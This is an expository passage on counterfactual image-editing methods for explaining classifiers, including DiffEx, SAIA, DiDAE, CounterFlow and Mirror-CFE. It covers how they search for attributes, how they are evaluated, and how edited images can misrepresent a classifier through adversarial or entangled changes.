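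The number $s$ sets the strength of the edit, and a minus sign in front of the second term removes the attribute instead of adding it. The mask $M$ limits the edit to places where the network's attention to the words is high and the two predictions differ strongly. It is 1 in those places and 0 elsewhere. The attention map has only 16 by 16 cells, but the difference between the predictions follows object outlines more closely. An edit for "black beak" should therefore leave the leaves and most of the bird unchanged.

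### Attributes named in words

Kazimi and colleagues' method, DiffEx, edits images with LEDITS++. It first prompts GPT-4, a 2023 language model that also accepts images, to list every feature that an image editor might change in a domain such as birds. The prompt includes a few images from the domain. GPT-4 returns a hierarchy in which "beak" includes colour, shape and size, and "beak colour" includes yellow, orange, black and so on.

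The score of an attribute $s$ is the classifier's average output after the edit:

$$f(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C\big(g(x_i,s)\big).$$

To report how much an attribute matters, Kazimi and colleagues add it to sample images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and average the difference between the edited and unedited images' scores. Here $g(x_i,s)$ is image $i$ with the attribute added, and $C$ is the classifier's score for the class of interest.

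Trying every entry on every image would take too long. At 1.78 seconds per edit, LEDITS++ would take about 51 days to make the 2.5 million edits in a search as large as StylEx's. DiffEx instead uses a *beam search*, which follows only a few branches of the hierarchy at a time. It scores the broadest categories, keeps the best $B$ of those that reach a threshold $\delta$, and expands only these. A more specific attribute stays in the search only if it scores higher than the category above it.

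Suppose the class of interest is the black-billed cuckoo, $B$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.3. All the sample images show yellow-billed cuckoos.

| Level | Average score after the edit | What the search does |
|---|---|---|
| Broad category | Beak 0.40, eye 0.35, wings 0.20, tail 0.15 | Expands beak and eye |
| Property | Beak colour 0.55, beak shape 0.38, eye colour 0.45, eye size 0.30 | Expands beak colour and eye colour |
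| Value | Black beak 0.80, orange beak 0.35, red eye 0.50 | Keeps black beak and red eye, with black beak first |

The search never tries any wing pattern, which avoids many edits. But an instruction as vague as "beak" may hardly change the picture, and if that category had scored only 0.25, the search would have dropped it without trying a black beak. The search can also miss combinations. In one of the paper's examples, a hairband and a new lip colour each had little effect on an age classifier, but together they clearly shifted its prediction towards younger. If both had fallen below the threshold on their own, the search would not have tried them together.

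The hierarchy lets DiffEx test both a general feature and its specific types. StylEx's list for its age classifier includes the colour of facial hair. DiffEx finds that beards in general make its age classifier rate a face as older, and that a Balbo beard, which has no sideburns and a separate moustache, has a considerably larger effect than a full beard. A heatmap could at best mark the lower face for both beards.

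For a classifier of bird species, the most influential attributes were the colour of the upperparts and the colour of the head, at 0.55 each. Beak shape scored 0.38, beak colour 0.37, eye colour 0.28 and feather texture 0.04. It isn't clear that the two beak scores measure separate effects. They could be nearly equal because the classifier uses both properties, or because each edit also partly changed the other property. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that some edits may be entangled, and they asked participants to rate the entanglement.

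The scores also depend on the strength of each edit. Eyebrows scored 0.74 for the age classifier and hair only 0.10, but this may partly reflect how much the editor changed the eyebrows. StylEx moves every coordinate by a fixed amount, whereas a text instruction does not fix the size of the edit. The scores are therefore safer to read as evidence that the classifier responds to an attribute than as a precise ranking.

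### What DiffEx gains and loses compared with StylEx

DiffEx doesn't train a generator, and it gives each edit a name that states the intended change. It can also edit whole scenes. Adding a tractor or a dirt road raised an urban-rural classifier's score for "rural", and removing caviar from a plate raised a food classifier's score for "fast food".

Kazimi and colleagues also argue that DiffEx finds more attributes than StylEx, and they list the top ten for each domain beside the shorter StylEx lists. This comparison is weak because the lists describe different classifiers, and a longer list for one classifier doesn't show that StylEx missed anything in another. The DiffEx experiments used new classifiers, including a CLIP-based one for leaves and FLAIR, a model trained on retinal scans with text descriptions.

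Some of the attributes are also poor explanations because they name a disease instead of a visible feature. For retinal disease, the highest-scoring attribute is "glaucoma". The editor adds whatever it learned to associate with that word, so a viewer still has to work out which visible change raised the score. "Leaf disease" has the same problem for a classifier of healthy and sick leaves.

The most important loss is that DiffEx can't find an attribute that isn't on its list. GPT-4 produces the list from the pictures without access to the classifier, so the entries are things a person might think to name. The sample of the bird list in the paper includes the shape, size and colour of the eye but not the eye ring. If the full list also lacked the ring, DiffEx couldn't find that a cuckoo classifier relies on it, although editing the eye's colour might accidentally change the ring too. A white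 square in the corner of a photograph, like the one Birchfield planted, is even less likely to be listed. StylEx doesn't need anyone to think of the attribute beforehand, as long as its generator has learned to draw it.

A generator trained without the classifier can leave out decisive details, as it did for leaves and retinas in the StylEx experiments. DiffEx uses a general image generator that was not trained with any of the classifiers. Even if the instruction names the right detail, such as "subretinal haemorrhage", the generator may still draw it incorrectly.

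### Searching beyond a fixed list

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, a program that chooses which attributes to test in response to the classifier's scores instead of working from a fixed list. A language model proposes an attribute, generates or edits images to test it, and reads the scores. When it reaches a conclusion, it generates new images with and without the attribute. If the two groups' scores don't differ enough, it starts again with the unexpected scores as evidence. In one run, SAIA first concluded that a model relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. The new images that scored highest showed a child playing with the bear, so SAIA changed its hypothesis.

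To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models, each of which lowers its score for an object when a chosen attribute is missing. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions from similar programs without the checking stage.

Another ten models relied on two attributes. SAIA identified both attributes in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five that accepted either one. Li and colleagues think SAIA probably stops once it has found one sufficient attribute. A classifier that accepts either a yellow beak or a yellow eye ring would be a hard case for the same reason. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. A current model might well propose better hypotheses, but it could still test only the attributes it proposed.

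*GIFT*, a framework by Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), reverses the order by starting from counterfactual images. It turns the changes in them into candidate explanations in words, then edits further images to measure whether each candidate affects the classifier. The candidates therefore come from changes that have already affected a decision, not from a general list of bird or face attributes. Whether it finds a rare attribute still depends on the starting images.

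### Directions in a feature dictionary

DiDAE, short for disentangled diffusion autoencoder, doesn't need words to make an edit. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, start with a large pretrained network such as CLIP and keep its weights frozen. The network turns a photograph into a *representation* $z$, which for the version of CLIP they use is a list of 768 numbers. A diffusion model learns to draw photographs with $z$ as its condition. The edit moves the representation by an amount $\delta$ along a feature direction $v$ of length 1,

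$$z'=z+\delta v,$$

and the diffusion model draws the result.

The program first computes the stored noise for the photograph under $z$ and then repeats the steps under $z'$, as in the method of Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues. The noise is meant to preserve whatever $z$ doesn't determine, such as pose and layout. Bender and colleagues note that nothing guarantees it will preserve only that. In their generator for ordinary photographs, the noise can encode so much of the picture that the edit has almost no effect. Starting from a less complete inversion strengthens the edit but reproduces the photograph less exactly.

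More exact inversion doesn't always flip the classifier's prediction more often. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 53.0% of edits flipped the prediction with the exact method and 44.5% with DDIM inversion. On Square, a synthetic set of small images of a square on a plain background, DDIM inversion did slightly better, with 55.2% against 50.5%.

The directions come from a *dictionary*, a list of feature directions in the frozen network's space. Bender and colleagues build it in three ways.

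The supervised dictionary requires images with labels for the attributes. Let each row of $Z$ be the representation of one image, with the average subtracted, and let each row of $S$ hold its labels. The method looks for directions, the columns of $\Omega$, that satisfy

$$\min_{\Omega}\|Z\Omega-S\|_F^2\quad\text{such that}\quad\Omega^\top\Omega=I.$$

The first part makes an image's position along each direction match its label as closely as possible, and the condition keeps all the directions at right angles to each other. This is an orthogonal Procrustes problem. It has an exact solution, $\Omega=UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $Z^\top S$.

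Suppose the representation has only two numbers. Because yellow beaks and yellow eye rings occur together, the label for beak colour varies with these numbers in the proportion (2, 1) and the label for eye-ring colour in the proportion (1, 2). These two directions are the columns of $Z^\top S$, and they overlap heavily, with a cosine of 0.8. The Procrustes solution turns both by the same amount, giving (1, 0) for the beak and (0, 1) for the eye ring, whereas Shen and colleagues' method for faces, described earlier, leaves one direction as it is and subtracts the overlap from the other.

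The second dictionary needs no labels. It uses the singular vectors of $Z$, which are the perpendicular directions in which the representations vary most, in decreasing order. These directions don't necessarily match single attributes. On Square, one direction changed the brightness of the square and another the brightness of the background, but two others each mixed horizontal and vertical position. When two properties vary equally, any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane accounts for the variation equally well, so the singular vectors don't have to line up with horizontal and vertical position.

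The third dictionary comes from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild each representation from a few directions in a long list. The list can have more directions than the representation has numbers. Bender and colleagues use a public dictionary with 6,144 directions for CLIP's 768 numbers. This approach suits photographs because the world has thousands of attributes and any one photograph contains only a few.

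The researchers illustrate this with pictures that each contain, on average, four of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. Each picture's representation has 512 entries, too few to give every number a direction perpendicular to all the others. Turning off one entry in the sparse dictionary erased one number and left its neighbours in place. The researchers kept only the pairs of original and edited pictures in which only the chosen entry had switched off, so the examples show that such clean edits are possible but not how often they occur.

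The supervised dictionary has the same limitation as DiffEx's list, because it has no direction for an attribute that nobody labelled. The other two can contain unnamed attributes, but then a person has to interpret the edits, as in StylEx. Automatic names help only partly. In one sparse dictionary, a direction automatically named "bin" changed the body of a railway carriage. If the frozen network's representation doesn't record the colour of a small eye ring, none of the dictionaries can have a direction that changes it.

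### How far to move and whether the score would flip

A fixed step is too small for some images and too large for others. DiDAE therefore measures where a separate set of real images lies along each direction and moves the edited image to the end of that range. If a cuckoo's position along the beak-colour direction is 1.0 and the highest position among the real images is 4.5, the step is 3.5.

The limit applies to each direction separately, so an edit that combines several directions can still produce a representation unlike that of any real image. For example, a black beak and a yellow eye ring may each be common in the photographs but hardly ever occur on the same bird.

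To decide whether to move up or down, DiDAE uses a linear stand-in for the classifier:

$$P(z)=w^\top z+b.$$

The program fits $w$ and $b$ so that $P(z)$ comes as close as possible to the difference between the classifier's two logits on the training images. A step of $\delta$ along $v$ then changes the stand-in's score by $\delta\,w^\top v$. The score reaches zero, the decision boundary, at a step of

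$$\delta^*=-\frac{P(z)}{w^\top v}.$$

Suppose an image has a score of 1.2 and the allowed step along both of two directions is 3.5.

| Direction | $w^\top v$ | Step needed to reach the boundary | Score after the allowed step | Flip in the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak colour | −0.4 | 3 | 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2 | Yes |
| Eye-ring colour | −0.2 | 6 | 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 | No |

Changing the eye ring lowers the score by 0.7, which isn't enough to flip it, but the classifier may well use the eye ring. DiDAE takes the full step of 3.5 and uses $\delta^*$ only to test whether that is far enough, since a step of $\delta^*$ would leave the image exactly on the boundary.

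The test is most useful with a large dictionary. DiDAE can fit the stand-in with a penalty that sets most directions' weights to zero, then generate images only for the remaining directions that pass the test. When there are thousands of directions, changing just one within its range often isn't enough to reach the boundary, so the method can also lower one direction and raise another in the same edit, for example to replace rocks with grass.

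An edit that changes the stand-in's predicted class may not change the real classifier's, because the real classifier may not be linear and the generated image may not contain the intended change. Confirming the effect requires running the real classifier on the generated image.

### Straight across the boundary or along one axis

The shortest way to change the stand-in's score is to move along $w$, straight across the decision boundary. Several fast methods choose a single direction per classifier in this or a similar way. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) finds single directions that produce counterfactuals for a whole collection of images, and *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses a text-to-image model and needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. A single direction mixes attributes when the classifier relies on several at once.

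Suppose a blond-hair classifier was trained on photographs in which nearly all the blond people were women. It gives a weight of 0.8 to blondness and 0.6 to looking female. An image of a blond woman is at (1, 1) on these two axes, and real images range from −1.2 to 1.2 on each.

| Edit | New position (blond, female) | Length of the step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.4 |
| Straight across the boundary | (−0.2, 0.1) | 1.5 | −0.1 |
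| Hair only, to the limit | (−1.2, 1) | 2.2 | −0.36 |
| Sex only, to the limit | (1, −1.2) | 2.2 | 0.08 |

The edit straight across the boundary needs the shortest step, but it makes the face both less blond and less female. A viewer can't tell from the picture whether the classifier responded to the hair, the sex or both. The two longer edits separate these effects and lower the score by 1.76 and 1.32. With real faces, make-up may also change, because it correlates with both attributes in the photographs.

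The mixed edit is faithful in one respect, since the classifier uses both attributes and $w$ combines them in the right proportions. But a viewer can't recover those proportions from a single picture. GANalyze's single direction has the same drawback.

Editing along one axis may also fail to flip the decision. In the example, changing the sex alone brings the score down only to 0.08, because the blond hair still counts in favour of "blond". Bender and colleagues found the same conflict in their CelebA classifier. When it relied about equally on hair and sex, changing only one left the other pointing to the original class, and whether the decision flipped was close to a coin toss.

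To test whether edits mix attributes, the researchers compared DiDAE with DAE, an earlier diffusion autoencoder that moves straight across the boundary. They made two edits of each image and used a separate network to locate the results on two axes, one for the attribute in the label and one for the attribute correlated with it. On Square, where the brightness of the background predicted the brightness of the square in 98% of the training images, DAE never crossed the boundary. On CelebA, DAE's two edits of a face coincided and ran diagonally, changing hair colour and sex together. DiDAE's two edits of an image ran parallel to the axes and roughly at right angles to each other.

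The design of these experiments somewhat favours DiDAE. On Square, the frozen network had learned to output the brightness and position of the square, so suitable directions already existed. On CelebA, the separate network that measured the edits was trained on the same labels as DiDAE's dictionary, as Bender and colleagues acknowledge.

A fairer test is Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue in which the hospital an image comes from is correlated with whether it shows a tumour. Here DiDAE used a sparse dictionary made without labels. It scored only 7.9, compared with 71.8 on CelebA, on a scale from 0 (an image's two edits change the same thing) to 100 (the edits are at right angles). The good separation on CelebA's faces may therefore depend heavily on the labels. DAE scored 0 on both datasets. It was the only single-direction method tested, and Bender and colleagues assume that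 the others would behave like it.

Ordinary photographs are even harder to edit. On ImageNet, edits along a single direction often changed the whole scene. Bender and colleagues suggest that faces all resemble one another, so moving in a straight line from one face leads to another plausible face, while photographs of two kinds of railway carriage form many separate groups with no realistic images between them. They haven't tested this explanation.

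### Why some methods are thousands of times faster

DiDAE makes an edit with one addition, one inversion and one pass through the generator. Many other diffusion methods repeatedly compute the gradient of the classifier's score and use it to steer the image. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues explain in *CounterFlow* (2026) that one of these methods, DiME, runs a series of denoising steps inside each steering step, so its computation grows with the square of the number of steps. FastDiME estimates the clean image in one step instead, which makes it roughly 20 times faster. ACE builds an adversarial change and uses a diffusion model to turn it into a realistic one. SCE, which Bender, Herrmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, also relies on gradients.

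Bender and colleagues measured all of these on one graphics processor. The table gives the number of edited images per second.

| Method | Square | CelebA | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiDAE | 47.8 | 14.3 | 0.35 |
| DAE | 57.1 | 15.6 | 1.07 |
| FastDiME | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| DiME | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ACE | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| SCE | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

On the Square dataset, DiDAE produced 47.8 images a second, about 2,000 times as many as DiME, ACE and SCE, which each produced 0.02 to 0.03. However, Square's images are only 64 by 64 pixels. On the larger tissue images, DiDAE was about 17 times as fast as SCE and slightly slower than FastDiME. DAE was faster than DiDAE on all three datasets, so the speed comes from avoiding gradients, not from the dictionary.

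The figures exclude generator training. Bender and colleagues consider this fair because every method in the table needs one generator for each kind of image.

CounterFlow is also fast, but because it learns to move an image directly towards another class without adding noise first. For training, the program pairs each image $x_0$ with a similar image $x_1$ that the classifier assigns to the target class. A network learns the velocity $x_1-x_0$ at points along the straight line between them, and an extra term in the loss rewards changes that produce the target class. To edit a new image, the program follows the learned velocities from start to finish.

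The pairing keeps the changes small but doesn't separate attributes. If the nearest black-billed cuckoo usually has a red eye ring as well as a black beak, the network learns to change both. So CounterFlow may quickly produce a realistic black-billed cuckoo without showing which of the two marks the classifier used.

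## When an edited image misrepresents the classifier

An edited image can leave it unclear why the classifier's score changed, as CounterFlow's edits may. It can also hide the cause completely, if the change that affected the score is too faint to notice, or point to the wrong cause, if the edit altered more than its label suggests. In all these cases, the classifier did compute the new score from the edited image, and the error is in what the viewer concludes from comparing the two images.

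### Flips without a visible reason

Tiny changes to many pixels can have a large total effect. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a linear classifier gives these numbers weights with an average size of 0.0001. Moving every number by one level on the scale from 0 to 255, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the logit by about 15, yet nobody could see the change. Repainting a beak that fills 1% of the picture, changing each number by 100 levels, would also raise the logit by about 15 at most if the weights there are of average size. Faint patterns also work on deep networks because these are close enough to linear over small steps.

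A program that searches for the smallest change that flips the classifier's decision will therefore tend to find faint patterns before visible features such as beaks. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), a method for explaining deepfake detectors, distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial attacks by whether the change is visible and plausible.

Keeping edits close to realistic images helps because photographs rarely contain the faint pattern that fools a given network. A diffusion model adds noise, which masks such a pattern, and then reconstructs only features typical of the photographs it was trained on. Methods such as ACE and SCE also compute the classifier's gradient through these denoising steps, which suppresses the part of the gradient that leads away from realistic images.

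Even a realistic edit may flip the decision by exploiting a local quirk in the classifier's scores. SCE, the method from the 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues, tries to avoid this by training a smoother copy of the classifier and following the copy's gradient. On the synthetic Square images, SCE flipped every decision with the smoothed copy and only 2% without it.

### Testing flips on a retrained copy

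To detect adversarial flips, Bender and colleagues train another copy of the classifier. It learns to reproduce the original's outputs but starts from different random weights. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, explain the reasoning: a pattern that exploits one network's particular weights should fail on a network whose training started from scratch, while a change of hair colour should affect both. The *non-adversarial rate* is the share of flips that the copy reproduces:

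$$\text{NA}=\frac{\text{flips in both the classifier and the copy}}{\text{flips in the classifier}}.$$

If a method flips 80 of 100 images and the copy also changes its prediction for 60 of those 80, the non-adversarial rate is 75%. Dividing by all 100 images gives the *non-adversarial flip rate*, 60%, which is the share of images with a usable flip. Both numbers are necessary. In the 2025 experiments, ACE had a perfect non-adversarial rate on Square but flipped only 3.4% of the images.

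When Bender and colleagues removed the restriction to realistic images from SCE, its non-adversarial rate on Square fell from 96.1% to 41.4%.

In a 2026 benchmark, Bender and colleagues applied the same test to a blond-hair classifier trained on CelebA photographs in which sex predicted hair colour 98% of the time. The results for SCE and DiME come from one run each, and the others are averages of four.

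| Method | Non-adversarial rate | Images with a usable flip |
|---|---|---|
| SCE | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| DAE | 95.4% | 53.6% |
| DiDAE | 82.7% | 58.9% |
| FastDiME | 28.5% | 8.4% |
| DiME | 19.9% | 19.5% |

ACE produced a usable flip for 25.0% of the images, also in one run. DiME's two numbers are nearly equal, so it must have flipped almost every image, yet the copy reproduced only a fifth of those flips. It would have ranked near the top on flips alone. DiDAE's share of usable flips is lower than SCE's partly because changing one attribute at a time often isn't enough to flip this classifier.

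These rates also depend on the classifier, so a method's rate on one is a poor guide to its rate on another. In 2025, with a blond-hair classifier trained on ordinary CelebA photographs, FastDiME's non-adversarial rate was 52.3% and ACE's was 80.4%. On a classifier of smiling, ACE's rate was 98.0%.

Bender and colleagues warn against treating SCE as the clear winner, despite its lead in the table, because two networks that learn from the same photographs can share the same weaknesses. A pattern that fools every network trained on CelebA would pass the test, even if it looked meaningless. To check for this, they picked 16 faces at random and displayed every attempt by every method. SCE had often added masks and odd textures to the faces. The classifier and the copy both responded to these, but few people would call them a change of hair colour.

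The benchmark's other criteria have the same weakness, because a separate network measures which attributes changed, and a transferable pattern may fool that network too. Bender and colleagues therefore put more weight on whether the edits help repair a classifier, as measured on real photographs. They also say their evaluation lacks a blinded study in which people judge unselected edits from every method.

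The copy can also cause the opposite mistake. It only approximates the original, so an edit that changes the hair and barely crosses the original's decision boundary may not cross the copy's. Some flips counted as adversarial are probably meaningful edits of this kind.

An easier test is to blur each edited image slightly and check whether the classifier still assigns it to the new class. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on handwritten digits. Blurring reduced the share of images assigned to the new class from 100% to 61% for ExpGAN and to 79% for C3LT, two earlier methods that use generators, but only to 99% for the paper's own method, Mirror-CFE.

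However, the blur test misses many adversarial edits. On images of blood cells, PGD, a standard adversarial attack, scored 99% both before and after blurring. Mirror-CFE's smallest edits scored the same, although Chowdhury and colleagues describe the blood-cell example they show as adversarial. The test could also wrongly reject genuine edits to fine-grained attributes, because a blur strong enough to remove a noise pattern might also remove a cuckoo's thin eye ring.

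Scores for closeness and realism don't solve the problem. In the same comparison, methods with some of the best closeness scores also produced many of the adversarial-looking edits. This is expected, because an invisible change leaves the image nearly identical to the original. The 2026 benchmark omits such scores because they favour many small changes over one clear change.

### Edits that change more than their label

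A clearly visible edit can still mislead if it changes something besides the attribute it is named for. Kazimi and colleagues asked 50 people to compare original images with DiffEx's edited versions for ten attributes of birds and ten of faces. The participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well each edit showed the intended attribute and how well it left everything else unchanged.

| Rating out of 5 | Birds | Faces |
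|---|---|---|
| Quality of the edit | 3.39 | 3.66 |
| Separation from other attributes | 3.16 | 3.20 |

Kazimi and colleagues conclude that the edits minimise unrelated changes. That seems generous for ratings so close to 3, the middle of the scale. Participants could also judge only the changes they noticed. A classifier may respond to a slight change in the eye ring that nobody looking for a new beak colour would spot, so the ratings may well understate the unrelated changes that affect the classifier.

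Suppose an edit labelled "black beak" also moves the eye ring halfway from yellow to red. The gap between the two cuckoos' logits falls by 2.0, and the viewer attributes the drop to the beak. A second edit changes only the eye ring, from yellow all the way to red, and the gap falls by 3.0. If the effects add up and are proportional to the size of the change, the half-changed ring accounted for 1.5 of the original 2.0, and the beak for only 0.5. The viewer couldn't have worked this out from the first edit alone, because it gives only the sum of the two effects.

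Averaging over many photographs doesn't remove the error. If the generator learned that black beaks and red eye rings go together, it will tend to add a red eye ring whenever it makes a beak black. DiffEx's influence score can also overstate an edit's effect, because it averages the size of each change in the classifier's score and ignores the sign. If an irrelevant edit raises the classifier's score by 0.5 in half the images and lowers it by 0.5 in the rest, the average change is 0, but the influence score is 0.5.

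A finding from DiffEx shows how hard it can be to rule out a side change. Adding a collar to an animal made a classifier much more likely to label it a dog. Kazimi and colleagues plausibly suggest that the classifier's training photographs showed more dogs than cats with collars. But the image editor also learned from photographs, probably with the same imbalance, so it could have made the face slightly more dog-like while adding the collar. Restricting the edit to the neck with a mask would test this.

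A mask doesn't help when two attributes occupy the same place, such as a beak's colour and its gloss. Dictionary methods are designed to separate such attributes by moving along one direction at a time. The 2026 benchmark measured this separation with a *sparsity* score. On CelebA, an edit scores 100 if it changes only hair colour or only sex, and 0 if it changes both equally. DiDAE scored 61.1, DiME 47.4, FastDiME 35.3, SCE 29.5 and DAE 20.8. DiDAE again has an advantage because its dictionary shares labels with the measuring network. The score covers only those two attributes, so a method could add make-up to every face without lowering it.

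An edit that makes side changes can still be useful. If it flips the classifier's prediction, the classifier responds to something in the full set of changes, but the flip doesn't show that any one of them is the cause. Further edits can narrow it down.

### Features that the edits leave out

A classifier may use the eye ring even if no edit ever changes it, because the generator may be unable to draw it. StylEx's generator couldn't draw the signs of retinal disease when it was trained without the classifier. Bender and colleagues describe DiDAE as "a lens, not a source of semantics", meaning that it can only combine directions already in its dictionary. In the CelebA benchmark, the dictionary had only two directions, for blond hair and sex, so no edit could have shown directly whether the classifier used make-up, which was also correlated with the labels.

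A large dictionary reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. DiDAE's linear stand-in uses a penalty to shorten the list of directions to test, and when two directions are correlated, the penalty often keeps one and drops the other. If yellow beaks and yellow eye rings nearly always occur together, the stand-in may predict the classifier's scores from the beak alone. The method would then never draw an eye-ring edit, even if the classifier used both.

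Some methods rarely change a feature that matters to the classifier, even though their generators can draw it. In a 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues tested several methods on a Square classifier that relied mainly on the brightness of the background. They compared how often the edits changed the background with how often the background outweighed the square in the classifier's decisions. A score of 100 means that these rates match. SCE scored 103.9, ACE 36.7, FastDiME 7.4 and DiME 0. DiME flipped the classifier's decision on about a third of the images, many of them adversarially, but anyone who trusted its edits would have concluded that the background was irrelevant.

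The 2026 benchmark uses a stricter version, which also lowers the score if the edits change the main feature too often. On CelebA, SCE scored 77.9, DiDAE 72.3 and DAE 24.0.

The absence of an edit is informative only if the method could have produced one. Researchers can test this directly by training another classifier to recognise eye-ring colour and running the method on it. If the method can't flip that classifier's decision, its failure to show the ring for the cuckoo classifier is not evidence that the cuckoo classifier ignores the ring. A heatmap is a useful second check because it doesn't depend on what a generator can draw. A bright patch on the eye that no edit explains would be a reason to look for a missing direction.

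### Explaining one black box with another

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using a generator at all, since a generator is itself a network that nobody fully understands. A bright spot in an edited scan may be there because the classifier responds to it, because the generator associates it with disease, or because the search happened to end there.

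In experiments by Kelly and colleagues, a GAN turned brain scans and photographs of skin lesions into images that the classifiers labelled positive. The edited images resembled one another much more than the originals had. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the GAN had learned a shortcut and was making nearly the same changes to every image. But they add that a shortcut in the classifier might have made this worse, and we can't tell from the images alone how much each network contributed.

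Their alternative uses parts of images that the classifier already labels as diseased. A program called ReX covers different areas of each image to find a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the label when everything else is blank. In a stronger version, called a complete explanation, removing those pixels from the full image must also change the label. The method then uses these pixels to explain why the classifier labelled another scan healthy.

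1. Find the diseased image that is closest to the healthy one, pixel by pixel.
2. List the different pixel values in that image's ReX explanation.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, either where the abnormality was in the diseased image or where a doctor chooses.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle a step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. Take larger steps until the label changes. If the image gets too far from the original first, start again with a larger rectangle.

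An optional last step smooths the rectangle's edges. The method doesn't require training a new model, and it always gives the same result for the same scan.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images that the classifiers had labelled negative. With complete explanations, it flipped the label of 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and 67% of the skin images within 0.48. When only small changes were allowed, it flipped more labels than the GAN and a diffusion method did. When larger changes were allowed, those two methods flipped more labels on the skin images, sometimes by replacing the lesion with a different one.

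The method removes the generator's influence, but it transfers only pixel values, without their arrangement. It can therefore show that a brighter patch is enough for the label "tumour", but it reveals little about shape or texture. It might darken a cuckoo's beak, for example, but couldn't lengthen it. The method also needs a varied set of diseased images to draw from.

Adversarial flips are a bigger worry. Kelly and colleagues measured whether the label changed and how close the image stayed to the original, and adversarial changes score well on both measures. They didn't test the flips on a retrained copy of the classifier. They would reply that an audit doesn't need realism, and that if a small, medically meaningless patch makes the classifier report a tumour, an auditor should know. This is a fair defence of the method as a search for weaknesses, but it doesn't show that the classifier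 relies on such patches in ordinary scans, which may never contain them.

Mirror-CFE, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, keeps a generator but lets the classifier determine the edit. It works in the classifier's own feature space, meaning the list of numbers $z$ that the last layer receives. Let $w$ be the difference between the new and the old class's weights, and $b$ the difference between their constants. The gap between the two logits is then $w^\top z+b$, and it is zero on the decision boundary. The method treats this boundary as a mirror and moves the features straight towards their reflection:

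$$z_k=z-2k\,\frac{w^\top z+b}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

At $k=0.5$ the features reach the boundary, and at $k=1$ they reach their mirror image across it, where the probabilities of the two classes have swapped. For example, if $w=(1,1)$, $b=0$ and $z=(-2,0)$, the gap is −2 and the new class has a probability of 0.12. At $k=0.5$ the features are $(-1,1)$ and the probability is 0.5. At $k=1$ they are $(0,2)$, the gap is +2 and the probability is 0.88.

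The method uses only the classifier until it has to produce a picture. It then has to train a network that draws an image from $z_k$, which brings back part of the original problem. Chowdhury and colleagues first trained this network to keep each edited picture close to the original, but it learned to add invisible noise that changed the classification. They replaced this rule with one that compares distances. For example, if the edited features are twice as far from the features of a real image of the new class as from those of the original, the edited picture should also be about twice as far from that real image as from the original, with the ratio matching to within 20%.

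The features alone also gave blurry pictures at higher resolutions, so Mirror-CFE adds details from the classifier's earlier layers to the drawing network's input. A CAM heatmap determines where the network may alter those details. A region that the heatmap misses keeps its original details, so the edit can repeat the heatmap's mistakes.

Even with the new rule, the first images past the decision boundary looked adversarial in two of the three clothing examples and in the blood-cell example. Continuing to the full reflection produced visible changes. The method also moves straight across the boundary, so it mixes attributes as DAE does. Chowdhury and colleagues tested it only on ResNets, using images of digits, clothing, blood cells, and faces with open or closed mouths.

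Methods like DiffEx, whose generators don't depend on the classifier, allow a simpler answer to the two-black-boxes objection. A researcher can give the same edited pictures to two classifiers, for example the one in question and one trained on photographs without the suspected shortcut. Both classifiers receive pictures with the same faults, so if only one classifier's output changes, the difference must come from the classifiers. This separates the generator's effects from the classifier's, though it doesn't show what the generator failed to draw.

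### Predicted flips that fail in the drawn image

DiDAE uses its linear stand-in for the classifier to predict the effect of each edit before drawing it. Bender and colleagues checked these predictions on a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats. Photographs of fireboats often show a jet of water. To make the classifier rely on the jet, the researchers trained it only on fireboats with a jet and lifeboats without one. They then ranked the directions of the public CLIP dictionary to see whether the water jet would rank first.

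An edit had to pass three tests to count as what Bender and colleagues call a *verified flip*. First, the stand-in had to predict a flip. Second, the real classifier had to change its decision on the drawn picture. Third, the program ran the picture through the frozen network again to confirm that the picture's coefficient (its position along the chosen direction) had moved the right way.

| Direction | Predicted flips | Verified flips |
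|---|---|---|
| Water jet | 444 | 92 |
| "Hertfordshire" | 309 | 4 |

"Hertfordshire" is an automatic label for a direction whose meaning is unclear. It ranked second in the dictionary by predicted flips, but only about 1% of its predictions were correct, compared with 21% for the water jet. An explanation based on the stand-in alone would have presented it as one of the classifier's main features.

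For the water jet, most of the loss came at the drawing stage. The real classifier changed its decision on only 109 of the 444 pictures. In 17 of those 109, the coefficient hadn't moved as requested, so something else in the picture must have caused the change.

The last test is fairly weak. It checks only the direction of the movement, so a tiny shift passes, and it doesn't check whether other coefficients moved too, so an entangled edit can pass. It also relies on the same network whose representation guided the drawing, without a retrained copy of the classifier, so it can't rule out an adversarial flip.

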